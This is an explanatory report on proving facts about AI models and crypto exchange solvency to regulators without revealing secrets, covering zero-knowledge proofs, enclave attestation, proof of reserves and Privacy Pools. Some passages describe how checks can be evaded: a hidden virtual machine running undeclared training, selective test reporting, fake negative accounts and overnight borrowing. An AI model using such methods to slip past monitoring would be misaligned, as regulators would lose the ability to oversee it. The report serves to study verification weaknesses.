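# Proving properties of AI models to regulators without revealing weights or data

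## What a laboratory would have to prove, and the tools for proving it

Privacy-preserving verification lets a company prove a fact about an AI model to a regulator, an auditor or the public while keeping secret mainly the model's weights (the billions of numbers it acquires in training and computes with afterwards) and its training data. It uses two kinds of tool. Zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographers have studied since the 1980s, can convince a sceptic that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Secure enclaves, which the big chip makers build into server processors, run a program out of reach of the machine's operator and sign a report identifying that program.

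The need for proof comes from how governments write rules for AI. The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions or multiplications), and Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that other rules for advanced AI also depend on training compute. Only the laboratory has the logs needed to count those operations. Outsiders also cannot check a test score, or a filter that stands between a model and its users. Regulators therefore want transparency, but *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) explains that providing it would mean revealing the material a company most needs to protect. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, describe a similar problem for customers who use a model over the internet and cannot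 tell whether the provider has swapped in a cheaper one.

### Three claims, in a form that a machine could check

A laboratory might want to claim that a training run used no more than X FLOP, that a particular model scored Y on a particular test, or that a particular safeguard runs on every request. These claims are too vague to prove, because a proof needs a statement about specific files and programs. The versions below therefore rely on commitments. A commitment is a short published value that ties the laboratory to a secret file, which it then cannot change without detection. K denotes the commitment to the weights.

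The compute claim then becomes that the laboratory knows a set of starting weights, a dataset and a training program such that running the program on the data turns the starting weights into the weights behind K, and the operations in that run, counted by rule R, number at most X. Stating the claim this way shows choices that are hard to see in the everyday sentence. If the starting weights came from an earlier model, the compute that went into that model is not counted unless R includes it, and Ansari lists fine-tuning an existing model among the known ways around a threshold. Failed runs and small experiments are also left out, perhaps rightly, but somebody has to decide whether to count them.

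For the test, the laboratory would have to prove that the weights behind K, given the questions behind a second commitment Q and the settings S, produce answers to which the grading program G gives an average mark of Y. S has to specify the prompt, the tools and the number of attempts. Otherwise, the laboratory could run the test twenty times and publish only the best run, giving a misleadingly high Y even though every run was honest.

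The safeguard claim is the most awkward to prove because of the word "every". A checkable version is that for each entry in a log L, either the filter F approved the request and the weights behind K produced the answer, or the user got a refusal. A machine can check ten million entries this way, but it cannot determine from L whether other requests reached the model without being logged.

### Hashes, commitments and Merkle trees

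A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Because files can be longer than their hashes, some different files must share a hash, but nobody knows a feasible way to find such a pair. The only way anyone can recover an unknown file from its hash is to guess files and hash them.

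Publishing a hash is therefore a simple commitment. According to Balan and colleagues, a commitment must be binding, so that its maker cannot later open it to a different value, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the content. A bare hash is binding, but it hides easily guessed content poorly. If a laboratory hashes a whole-number test score from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possible scores and see which one matches. To prevent this, the laboratory can hash the score together with a long random number that it keeps secret until it opens the commitment.

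With model weights, binding can fail even if nobody breaks the hash function. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns about hashing schemes that leave the order of the numbers unspecified, or that take the hash too early in loading, before the software has converted the weights to the format it will run. Under such a scheme, two models with quite different behaviour could share a hash.

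Often a regulator wants to check one item out of very many, such as one training step or one logged request. A Merkle tree allows this with a single commitment. Take four records, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function:

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
               /                  \
       h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
        /         \            /         \
  h1 = H(A)   h2 = H(B)   h3 = H(C)   h4 = H(D)
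```

The laboratory publishes only the root. If the regulator picks record C, the laboratory hands over C, h4 and h12. The regulator hashes C to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. If they match, C was in the tree when the laboratory published the root, and the regulator has not seen A, B or D. If the records are guessable, the laboratory needs to mix a separate random number into each one before hashing it. The number of extra hashes it hands over grows only with the logarithm of the number of records, from two for four records to twenty for a million.

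The tree cannot show that the laboratory included every record. If the laboratory had left out a fifth record, the root would be the same.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

Opening record C shows C to the regulator, and even that reveals too much if C contains weights or training data. The laboratory needs to prove facts about the committed file without opening it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual pattern for models, in which the owner publishes a commitment to the weights and then proves, for a given input, that the output came from those weights. *ZK-SR117* (2026) applies the same pattern to bank supervision, where a bank would prove fair-lending statistics to an examiner.

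Thaler (2022), in the book-length survey *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*, describes the properties such a proof system must have. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement. Soundness means that a false statement has only a negligible chance of being accepted, however hard the prover tries. Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. For a regulator, it is also very important that the proof is short ("succinct") and that checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation.

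A verifier can check a huge computation without redoing it. Thaler introduces the idea with Freivalds' algorithm, an old method that suits neural networks because most of their computation is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), but the last entry should be 50. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3. Multiplying B by this pair gives (28, 38), and multiplying A by that gives (104, 236). Multiplying the claimed product by the same pair gives (104, 239). The two results would match if the claim were correct, so the verifier rejects it.

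For matrices with n rows and n columns, this check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product the ordinary way takes n³. At n = 10,000, the ordinary way takes over three thousand times as many multiplications. If the verifier draws each random number from p possible values, a false product passes the check with probability at most 1/p, and p can be extremely large.

The check works only if the prover cannot predict the pair of numbers. A prover who knew in advance that the pair would be 2 and 3 could claim (46, 48) as the second row. Both entries are wrong, but the claim would pass because 46 × 2 + 48 × 3 is still 236.

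Freivalds' check reveals all three matrices to the verifier. In full proof systems, the prover commits to its numbers and answers random challenges about them, and Thaler treats secrecy as something designers can add at the end. These systems still depend on random challenges, so a laboratory would have to interact live with every verifier. The transcript of one exchange would convince nobody else, because an outsider cannot rule out that the laboratory knew the challenges in advance.

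The Fiat-Shamir method removes the need for the prover and verifier to exchange messages. The prover computes the challenge itself by hashing the statement and everything it would have sent up to that point, which in the example means A, B and the claimed product. Changing the claimed product changes the hash and therefore the challenge, so a cheating prover can no longer learn the challenge first and fit a false product to it. It can only try false products until one happens to pass the challenge its hash produces, and with p around 2^128 no computer will find one. The hash must cover everything the prover could vary, or the prover can again fit a false claim to a known challenge. The resulting proof is a single file that anyone can check at any time. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses this method in a system that attaches a constant-size proof to a neural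 network's output.

Thaler calls short proofs of this kind "arguments". Convincing proofs of false statements exist, and soundness assumes that nobody has the computing power to find one.

### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave instead runs the computation once, in the ordinary way, and hardware attestation provides evidence of what ran. A laboratory might, for example, agree to run a regulator's test on its model in a data centre that neither fully trusts.

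The processor first isolates a region, called an enclave, for the job. The hypervisor, the program that divides a server into several virtual machines, can normally read everything inside each of them, but the hardware blocks it from reading an enclave. The hardware also encrypts all data the processor sends to the separate memory chips, using a key that the hardware generates and that no software can read. Someone tapping the memory sees scrambled data but, as Gloria Z notes, can still see the pattern of addresses the processor accesses.

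Next, as the software loads, the chip measures it by hashing each stage and combining that hash with a running value. The final value, called the measurement, depends on every stage and on their order. Changing one line of the grading program changes the measurement, provided the chip measures that program. Settings that the operator can pass in from outside the measured image are a known weakness.

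The chip now produces a signed report, called the attestation, that contains the measurement and the firmware versions. The report should also include a random number that the regulator has just sent, so that the laboratory cannot reuse an old report. The regulator checks the signature by following a chain of certificates to the chip's vendor, such as Intel, AMD or NVIDIA, which put a unique secret key into the chip at the factory. Gloria Z points out that without this chain, the regulator would know only that some key had signed a hash.

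The secrets go into the machine only after this check. The weights arrive encrypted, and the laboratory's key server releases the decryption key once it has confirmed that the measurement matches the expected value. The regulator can do the same with the test questions. If the software loads the weights before attesting, they sit for a time on a machine that nobody has vetted.

Large models run on several GPUs, each with its own memory outside the main processor's control. Each GPU therefore needs its own attestation and an encrypted link to the processor. NVIDIA has offered both commercially since 2024, beginning with its H100 chip.

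The *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a specification from the internet standards body IETF, names the roles in attestation. The machine is the attester and its report is the evidence; a verifier appraises the evidence against a policy, and a relying party acts on the result. The policy is essentially a list of acceptable measurements, each of which is a hash. A hash doesn't show what a program does, so somebody has to read the source code, decide that it does what the regulator wants, and confirm that it compiles into the program with that hash. For a laboratory's own closed software, this may be the hardest part of the process.

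The method fits the test claim well, at least. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work on "attestable audits", which run safety benchmarks inside an enclave so that outsiders can verify which model was tested and under what conditions.

### What each tool costs and what it rests on

Zero-knowledge proofs add far more overhead than enclaves. Allen and colleagues put the overhead of an enclave below 7% for a language model with 8 billion parameters (weights) and near zero for one with 70 billion. For zero-knowledge proofs, they cite a benchmark in which proving one run of a network with about 18 million parameters took on the order of a minute on a high-end server.

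In exchange, the proof requires much less trust. It relies on certain mathematical problems being hard, whereas an attestation relies on the chip's maker, on very complicated hardware having no flaws, and on whoever guards the building, since makers of the server enclaves now in use do not claim that they withstand an attacker with physical access. Industry has mostly accepted the need for this additional trust. *ZK-SR117* describes enclaves as the dominant commercial answer to the problem of proving compliance without revealing data.

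Zero-knowledge proofs and enclaves also differ in whose secrets they can protect. In an ordinary zero-knowledge proof, the prover must hold all the secret inputs unencrypted, so a laboratory can hide its weights from the regulator, but the regulator cannot hide its test questions from the laboratory. An enclave can take in secrets from both sides. The cryptographic alternative is multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without pooling their inputs. The best system that Allen and colleagues report takes about five minutes to produce each token (a word or a piece of one) with a 7-billion-parameter model.

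### Five questions to put to any proof

A flawless proof or attestation can still be of little use to a regulator. Five questions help to determine whether one is useful, and they apply to banks and cryptocurrency exchanges as much as to AI laboratories.

1. Is it about the right object? A score for the weights behind K tells the public something only if those same weights answer the public's requests. This link, model binding, needs evidence of its own. In principle shared commitments can tie the proofs for training, testing and deployment together, but in 2025 Balan and colleagues knew of no system that had done it from end to end.

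2. Is everything covered? Gloria Z gives the plainest example. Next to the virtual machine that attests to approved software, the hypervisor can start a second one that runs something else, and neither has any view of the other. In a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, a hidden 1% would get through 10^24 FLOP in roughly 100 days. That is a tenth of the EU's threshold.

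3. For how long does it hold? The weights behind K never change, so a score for them stays true. A claim about a running service is more perishable. An attestation describes what the machine loaded at launch, and an intruder who takes over the operating system afterwards can alter the program without altering the measurement. Attestations also go stale when researchers find a flaw in the firmware version that they name.

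4. Who must the verifier still trust? With an enclave the list starts with the chip maker. With a proof it is shorter but not empty: some proof systems need a trusted party to generate their public parameters, and in every case people wrote the statement and the software that checks it.

5. Does the proved statement imply what the regulator cares about? A training threshold is a stand-in for dangerous capability. Ansari argues that a capability which would take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length before replying. The laboratory could prove the smaller number without any trickery, and the regulator would still have the capability to deal with.

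## Proof of reserves at cryptocurrency exchanges

Cryptocurrency exchanges already publish proofs about their private financial records, and have done so long enough that the weak points are well known. An exchange usually pools its customers' coins in a few large accounts and keeps a private ledger of how much it owes each customer. If coins disappear, the exchange can keep operating as long as new deposits cover withdrawals. Mt. Gox, once the largest Bitcoin exchange, went bankrupt in 2014. According to Deng and Clark's *Xiezhi*, its 744,000 missing bitcoins had gone unnoticed for years.

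A proof of reserves should reveal such a shortfall early. Mohamed and Karame (2026), in *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities*, describe how it works at today's large exchanges. The exchange publishes a commitment to all customer balances, proves that the balances total at most X, and proves that it owns assets worth at least X.

An exchange can prove its assets more easily than its debts. The blockchain is a public ledger where anyone can read the balance of any address. Spending from an address requires a secret key, so an exchange can show that it controls the address by signing a fresh message with that key. *Provisions* (Dagher, Bünz and colleagues, 2015) reports that Mt. Gox used a cruder method in 2011, moving more than 420,000 bitcoins in a single transaction. Customers could see that the coins existed, but not how many Mt. Gox owed.

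### A Merkle sum tree

Only the exchange has the ledger of debts. In 2013 Greg Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, proposed a way for customers to check the total between them. It uses a Merkle tree in which every node also carries a sum. With four customers and balances of 40, 25, 20 and 15, the tree looks like this:

```
                  total 100
                /           \
             65               35
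           /    \           /    \
      A: 40    B: 25    C: 20    D: 15
```

Each leaf holds a customer's balance and a hash of that balance, the customer's identity and a random number. Each node above the leaves holds the sum of its two children's balances and a hash of that sum and both children's hashes. The exchange publishes the top node.

To check, customer C needs her random number, D's node and the node marked 65. She adds 20 and 15 to get 35, adds 65 to get 100, and checks the hashes as in an ordinary Merkle tree. The leaf includes the customer's identity because otherwise an exchange with two customers who each hold 20 could show them both the same leaf and report 20 while owing 40.

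Now suppose that the exchange has only 70 in its wallets. It can invent a fifth customer with a balance of minus 30 and tuck that account in next to A:

```
                    total 70
                  /          \
              35               35
            /    \           /    \
         10     B: 25    C: 20    D: 15
        /   \
   A: 40   fake: -30
```

B's check involves the numbers 10 and 35, C's 15 and 35, and D's 20 and 35, all of which look fine. Only A receives a node with a negative balance, and if A doesn't check, or A's software doesn't reject negative numbers, the exchange has hidden 30 of its debt. A proof that every balance in the tree is zero or more would prevent this, but with Maxwell's design the exchange could prove it only by revealing everyone's balance.

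The tree reveals too much, because C learns D's exact balance and everyone learns the exchange's total debts. *SNARKed Merkle Sum Tree*, a later proposal for a more private version, points out that an attacker who opens many small accounts can learn much more. According to *Provisions*, a Princeton CITP blog post by one of Dagher's co-authors, exchanges gave privacy as their reason for relying on auditors instead.

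### From Provisions to the proofs now in use

Provisions, the scheme that Dagher and colleagues published in 2015, replaces the tree with a list of commitments that anyone can add up without opening them. The commitment to a balance b is g^b · h^r, where g and h are fixed public elements of a mathematical group and r is a random number that hides b. Multiplying the commitments for A and B gives

g^40 · h^r₁ × g^25 · h^r₂ = g^65 · h^(r₁ + r₂),

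which is a commitment to 65. Multiplying the whole list gives a commitment to 100, though nobody outside the exchange can tell that the number inside is 100. The exchange commits to its total assets in a similar way, hiding its own addresses in a crowd of other people's, and then proves in zero knowledge that the assets cover the debts.

Negative balances are a worse danger here than in the tree, because no customer can see the number inside another customer's commitment. Exponents also wrap around to zero when they reach q, the size of the group, so a balance of q − 30 counts as −30 in the sum. The exchange therefore has to prove that each balance lies between 0 and 2^51, a range that covers every bitcoin that can ever exist, counted in Bitcoin's smallest unit. It commits separately to each of the balance's 51 binary digits, proves that every digit is 0 or 1 without revealing which, and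 shows that the digits together make up the committed balance. This rules out q − 30, which is about 256 binary digits long.

In tests, a single server took a few hours to produce the proof for two million customers, and the proof was less than 20 gigabytes. Dagher and colleagues thought it would be practical for an exchange to repeat this daily.

The big exchanges adopted proof of reserves only after FTX, then one of the largest, collapsed in November 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Binance, the world's largest exchange, started with a Merkle sum tree. BeInCrypto reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argued that such trees protected privacy and handled negative balances poorly, and recommended zero-knowledge proofs.

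Binance has since switched to zero-knowledge proofs. It commits to the balances with an ordinary Merkle tree, without sums, and adds a short zero-knowledge proof that the leaves add up to the claimed total. A customer can find her own leaf without learning her neighbours' balances, and any outsider can check the addition. Mohamed and Karame regard the schemes at Kraken, OKX and Gate.io as adaptations of this one. They report that a 32-core machine takes about a minute to cover 700 customers. At that rate, one machine would need about a day for a million customers.

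### Accounts that nobody checks

A zero-knowledge proof of the sum doesn't show that the Merkle tree includes every customer. If the exchange omits one, only that customer can notice.

Suppose that a random 5% of customers check that the proof includes their accounts, and the exchange leaves out 20 accounts. The chance that none of those 20 customers checks is 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so the exchange gets caught about 64% of the time. If it leaves out 100 accounts, it gets caught more than 99% of the time. These odds depend on the number of accounts and not on the money in them, so a dishonest exchange would do best to leave out a few very large ones. Large holders are probably more likely to check, which helps somewhat.

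All of this assumes that the exchange cannot guess who will check. Jump Crypto's *Statistical Attacks on Proof of Solvency* (2022) argues that it often can, since customers usually start the check on the exchange's own website, where it can log who visits the page. For an exchange where 1% of customers check, the article calculates how many accounts the exchange could drop with a 90% chance of getting away with it. It could drop 10 if it has no idea who checks and a single complaint is enough to expose it. The number rises to 1,054 if the exchange can predict the checkers almost perfectly, and to 411,795 if it also takes 50 complaints before anyone acts. Jump Crypto does not claim that these last figures are realistic.

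Complaints may well fail, because a customer whose account is missing cannot prove it. She logs in with a password and doesn't sign her trades cryptographically, so the exchange could have altered any record of them. She could also be lying or have forgotten a withdrawal. Dagher and colleagues think this problem has no cryptographic solution as long as customers don't want to manage keys, and that settling such disputes will probably require regulation.

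Mohamed and Karame add an attack in which a customer colludes with the exchange. The exchange asks a large customer, Alice, to let it record her balance as zero for the next proof, and promises her priority when she wants to withdraw. Alice agrees and doesn't check the proof. She runs almost no risk, because if she loses faith in the exchange, she can still check, report the zero balance and claim to be a victim. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring the customer's signature on every change of balance, so that Alice would have to actually sign away her money to take part. Customers would then have to manage keys, which Dagher and colleagues had assumed they wouldn't do.

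### What the accountants had examined

The accounting firm Prager Metis fully audited FTX's financial statements twice, issuing clean opinions in July 2021 and April 2022. FTX went bankrupt seven months after the second opinion. According to *In the Matter of Francis Decker, CPA* (2026), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settled order against the lead auditor, the audit team did not know enough about crypto trading platforms to audit one. Above all, the team never understood FTX's dealings with Alameda Research, a trading firm owned by FTX's founder, and did not evaluate Alameda's ability to borrow virtually unlimited amounts from FTX. Decker neither admitted nor denied the findings.

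A loan of that kind appears in a ledger of customer accounts as a large negative balance. Adding up the ledger would have understated FTX's debts to its customers by the amount Alameda had taken out, just as the fake account above reduces 100 to 70. FTX's balance sheet for September 2022 would not have helped, because it left out both the cryptocurrency that customers had deposited and the corresponding debts to them.

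A different firm, Armanino, audited FTX's US arm in 2021 and also gave it a clean result. Armanino was then the best-known provider of proof-of-reserves reports, with Kraken and Gate.io among its clients. Blockworks' *FTX Auditor Is Pioneering Proof of Reserves* mentions critics' objection that Armanino's checks sometimes relied on software and information supplied by the client.

After FTX's collapse, Binance hired the accounting firm Mazars. On 7 December 2022, Mazars reported that Binance controlled 575,742 bitcoins, then worth over $9.6 billion, and that these fully covered its customers' bitcoin balances, according to Kitco News' *Binance users' Bitcoin accounts are 101% collateralized with BTC* (2022). The 101% ratio of reserves to customer balances took account of bitcoins that Binance had lent to customers, according to The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101%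 according to Mazars report* (2022), so here too a reader needed to know how the calculation treated loans.

Mazars had carried out an agreed-upon procedure rather than an audit. In such a procedure, the client chooses which checks to perform and the accountant reports the results. An auditor, by contrast, decides what to examine and gives an opinion on whether the company's financial statements are fair. In the *Proof of Reserve (“POR”) Report* (2022), Mazars had to define "collateralized" for the purpose of the engagement, and it gave no view on whether the checks were the right ones.

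Nine days later, Mazars suspended proof-of-reserves work for all crypto companies, saying that the public misunderstood the reports. In a statement quoted by NPR (2022), it said the reports contained "limited findings" about a moment in the past and were neither an assurance nor an audit opinion. Binance had also promised a full audit of its balance sheet, but Fortune (2023) reported the following February that the audit would be late.

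*Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), by staff at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, warns investors that such reports give no meaningful assurance. It says the procedures probably leave out the company's liabilities and don't establish whether the company borrowed the assets. Management can also decide whether to publish the result.

The warning is fair, but FTX had real audits of the kind it recommends. FTX's auditor, Prager Metis, agreed to pay $1.95 million to settle the FTX case and a separate one about its independence (SEC, 2024). Unlike a cryptographic proof, an audit can cover everything, but only if the auditor knows where to look.

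### Borrowed coins, other debts and other people's keys

An insolvent exchange could pass a proof of reserves even if every customer checked and no accountant were involved, because the proof describes a single moment. An exchange that publishes one every month can borrow coins the day before and return them the day after. At 10% annual interest, borrowing a billion dollars' worth costs about $274,000 a day, which is little for an exchange trying to hide a shortfall of that size. Mohamed and Karame call the attack trivial and well known, though they name no exchange that has been caught doing it.

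Two exchanges could also lend each other the same coins. The overlap is visible if both publish their addresses for the same moment, but Provisions hides addresses, so Dagher and colleagues designed an optional extension to detect it. Each exchange publishes a disguised tag for every address it uses. The same secret key always produces the same tag, so the tag for a coin counted twice appears in both lists. This works only if the exchanges agree to run their proofs at the same point in the blockchain, because otherwise they can move the coins to a new address between proofs. Buterin's preferred solution, quoted by CriptoNoticias, was a proof that updates with every new block.

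Even frequent proofs leave out some of an exchange's debts, because the tree lists only what the exchange owes to customers. The exchange also owes salaries and may owe money to lenders, some of whom may have a claim on the coins in its wallets. If it fails, its customers could have to compete with these creditors for its assets.

Proving assets has a similar problem, because a signature shows only that someone used the key. A friendly investor could sign on the exchange's behalf without intending to give up any coins. Gathering all the coins at one address wouldn't prevent this, since the exchange and the investor could split that address's key so that neither can spend alone. Dagher and colleagues consider this a fundamental limit, because no system can prove that its owner intends to pay. Deng and Clark point out that a secure enclave can make this collusion easier by letting a key's owner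 lend out the ability to produce the proof without lending the key itself.

### The case for imperfect proofs

Deng and Clark list most of these limits themselves and still think the proofs are worthwhile as "friction" against fraud and incompetence. A proof makes it harder to cover up a theft, including one by the exchange's owners, but doesn't prevent it.

The argument is strongest for a case like Mt. Gox. An exchange that loses coins and has a proof due next month must either admit the loss or commit a deliberate, complicated fraud by borrowing coins, inventing accounts, or choosing which customers to drop. It must then repeat the fraud every month. If a fresh 5% of customers check each time, an exchange that drops the same 20 accounts from six proofs in a row has a 99.8% chance of being caught, compared with 64% for a single proof. Borrowing the missing coins for a year costs 365 times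 as much as borrowing them for a day.

How far this holds in practice depends on which customers check. If the same 5% check every month, the five extra proofs add nothing. More frequent proofs also mean more work for customers, and *LPOR* (2026), which proposes a simpler scheme, still lists being hard for ordinary people to use as a main weakness of the widely used tree-based proofs. Jump Crypto suggests automatically sending every customer a proof, so that the exchange can't tell who looks at it, or having regulators open undercover accounts. Undercover accounts seem more promising, since a regulator would keep proper records and could act on one failed check.

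The computation that the cryptography requires is becoming less of an obstacle. Deng and Clark's scheme, Xiezhi, takes an exchange minutes to run and produces a proof of a few kilobytes that takes seconds to verify. Its main remaining bottleneck is proving control of the keys, a step the exchange needs to repeat only when it adds keys.

### The Binance theft and the law since 2025

In late October 2026 an attacker stole several billion dollars' worth of coins from Binance. White (2026), in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance*, put the theft at up to $5.5 billion and reported that the issuers of some of the stolen tokens had frozen about $2.4 billion of that. Two days later Binance (2026) announced that it had set aside more than $6.34 billion of its own funds to cover the loss.

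The same announcement included a new proof-of-reserves snapshot, taken at 00:00 on 31 October. Ten tokens, including Bitcoin and Ether, were fully backed again. Binance had replaced about 90% of the loss, and the rest was in less common tokens that it was still trying to buy. Binance's customers learned this within days, and it was much more than Mt. Gox's customers ever learned.

The full zero-knowledge proof needed 40 to 50 hours of computing. Binance expected to have it by 3 November but planned to reopen withdrawals on 1 November. During those two days, when a proof would have been most useful, customers deciding whether to take their money out would have had to trust the company's figures. Binance had also chosen when to take the snapshot, and took it after buying back the ten tokens.

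The snapshot also shows little about how the theft affected Binance itself. Binance replaced the money from its emergency fund, its corporate treasury, and part of an insurance fund for futures trading. A token can be 100% backed whether the company behind it has billions to spare or has just spent them. The proof of reserves does not show how much money Binance has left to cover another theft, which matters a great deal to customers worried about one. Binance publishes the balances of the emergency and insurance funds separately.

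Lawmakers have relied mostly on accountants. In 2015 an association of US state bank supervisors proposed requiring exchanges to demonstrate solvency, preferably with cryptographic proofs. The main US crypto law since then, the GENIUS Act of July 2025, contains no such requirement. It covers stablecoins, which are tokens that issuers promise to redeem at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must publish the composition of their reserves every month and have a registered accounting firm examine the report. The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify that the report is accurate, and knowingly certifying a false one is a crime.

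This division of labour makes sense for stablecoins. Their debts are public because anyone can count the tokens in circulation on the blockchain, but their assets are mostly bank deposits and government debt, and a cryptographic signature cannot prove that a bank deposit exists. For exchanges, the assets are on a public ledger and it is the debts that are recorded privately. The European Union's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires exchanges to keep customers' assets separate from their own, but it does not require them to publish a proof of reserves either.

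### What carries over to AI

The cryptography in these schemes has mostly held up. *Broken Proofs of Solvency in Blockchain Custodial Wallets and Exchanges* (Chalkias, Chatzigiannis and Ji, 2022) did find well-known exchanges using outdated hash functions or cutting hashes down to eight bytes, and bugs in the newer proof systems are also a risk. But FTX did not rely on a cryptographic flaw, and an exchange that borrows coins overnight doesn't need one either. The problem was what the statement left out, such as Alameda's loans, debts to other creditors, what the exchange held the day after the snapshot, or who really owned a key.

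An AI laboratory's proof about its training compute could fail in the same way if the laboratory did not declare all its chips. Undeclared chips would also be harder to detect than hidden debts, because every customer of an exchange knows their own balance and could notice if it was left out. No outsider could do the same for a training run on undeclared chips, unless the regulator can get records from someone else, such as the chip seller or the electricity supplier.

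## Selective disclosure in financial compliance

A proof of reserves is about a company's books, but banks and exchanges also have to check their customers. They check that a payment doesn't come from a theft, or that a customer is an adult, usually by looking at far more of the person's records than they need. Selective disclosure lets the customer prove that one fact without revealing the rest of their records.

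### The trouble with Tornado Cash

Because blockchains are public, anyone who learns a person's address can read all of that person's payments. *Blockchain privacy and regulatory compliance* (Buterin, Illum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a woman who pays for dinner from her crypto wallet. The restaurant can then follow her finances, and she can examine its revenue. Mixers prevent this by letting users pay into a common pool from one address and later withdraw to a new one, so that outsiders cannot see which deposit funded which withdrawal.

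The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the best-known mixer, in August 2022. According to Crypto Valley Journal, the authorities said that criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019, with a significant portion traceable to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Honest users had no good way to distance themselves from the criminals. Tornado Cash had a tool for proving exactly which deposit a withdrawal came from, but using it meant giving up the privacy that people had come for, and few did.

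Buterin and his co-authors, one of whom worked at the blockchain-tracing firm Chainalysis, proposed a compromise called Privacy Pools. A user proves that her money came from one of many approved deposits, without showing which.

### How the proof works

The simplest version has five steps.

1. Alice picks a long random number s and keeps it secret. From it she computes a deposit ID, H(s + 1), and a spending tag, H(s + 2), where H is a hash function. Nobody without s can tell that the two belong together.
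2. She pays one coin into the pool from her known address and publishes the deposit ID. The pool is a program on the blockchain, and it adds the ID to a Merkle tree of all deposits.
3. A set provider screens the deposits and builds a second Merkle tree containing only the IDs it approves. It publishes the list and its root.
4. Some weeks later, Alice asks the pool to pay a fresh address. She publishes her spending tag, the roots of both trees and a zero-knowledge proof that she knows a number s for which H(s + 2) is the tag and H(s + 1) is a leaf in both trees.
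5. The pool checks the proof, checks that nobody has used the tag before, and pays.

Tornado Cash does the same without the second tree. With two trees, the proof has to use the same ID in both, because deposit IDs are public and a thief could otherwise use her own ID for the first tree and Alice's for the second. The first tree is still necessary, since a dishonest provider could put the ID of a deposit that never happened in the second tree. With 8,000 approved deposits, an observer learns only that Alice's coin was one of them.

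Three more honest users, Bob, Carl and David, now join Alice, along with a thief, Eve, whose deposit everyone knows to be stolen. The four honest users each prove that their money came from the set {Alice, Bob, Carl, David}. Eve can't, because any set she uses must contain her own deposit. Once the other four have withdrawn, anyone can work out that the fifth withdrawal is hers. This hurts Eve only if shops and exchanges turn away money that comes without a proof excluding the stolen deposit.

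If a bank insists on knowing the exact deposit, Alice can use a set containing only her own, but the bank could then pass the proof on and expose her. Buterin and colleagues suggest that she instead prove that at least one of three statements is true: her money came from this deposit, the bank made the proof, or more than ten seconds have passed since the proof was made. The bank receives the proof within ten seconds and knows that it didn't make it, so the first statement must be true. Anyone who sees the proof later can't infer the first statement from it, because the third is true by then. An AI laboratory might want the same protection when it shows a sensitive result to a single regulator.

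### One company's list

In the original proposal, users choose among competing set providers with different rules. One provider might admit every deposit after seven days unless someone links it to a theft. Another might admit only small sums, once a month per person. Buterin and colleagues argued against giving any central body the power to screen everyone who enters, because companies, governments and criminals would all have reasons to try to control that body.

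The version in use is closer to what they argued against. The startup 0xbow launched it on Ethereum on 31 March 2025, ForkLog reported. Anyone may deposit, but only deposits on 0xbow's latest list can be withdrawn privately, according to *Privacy Pools*, a page by the blockchain-tracking group L2BEAT. 0xbow can refuse a deposit or remove one it approved earlier. It cannot keep the money, because the depositor can always withdraw it publicly to the original address.

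Privacy Pools is still small. Jaupi's *0xbow Raises $3.5 Million to Expand Privacy Pools* reported that it had handled about $6 million by November 2025, and L2BEAT now counts about 7,800 deposits on Ethereum, worth nearly $30 million. Size matters because each user hides among the others. *Privacy in Public*, a mostly admiring study by the data vendor Envio, found that about a tenth of withdrawals from the main pool came within two hours after a deposit of the same amount. Some of these matches are surely coincidences, but it is fairly easy to guess which deposit a careless user's withdrawal came from.

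The number of deposits 0xbow has rejected is hard to determine. Envio counted 440 public exits and 5,630 ordinary withdrawals on four blockchains, and treated the exits as rejections. But approved depositors can also exit publicly, and a rejected depositor may not have collected the money yet.

L2BEAT records two large exclusions, both on 11 March 2026. 0xbow published a root to which no deposit belonged, which blocked every private withdrawal for two hours. It also revoked its approval of every deposit in fxUSD, a dollar-linked token, for 13 days. Users who had done nothing new could no longer prove that their deposits were on the approved list. L2BEAT also warns that 0xbow could publish a list with only one deposit, so that a proof of membership would identify the user.

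### Where the law stands

Cryptography played no part in ending the sanctions dispute. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning the Tornado Cash programs at issue. The court reasoned that nobody could own or alter these programs, so they weren't property that the Treasury could block. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

People who build and run mixers still risk prosecution. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of unlicensed money transmission but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that the judge delayed the retrial because Storm's motion for acquittal is still pending. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that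 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who operated an older mixer.

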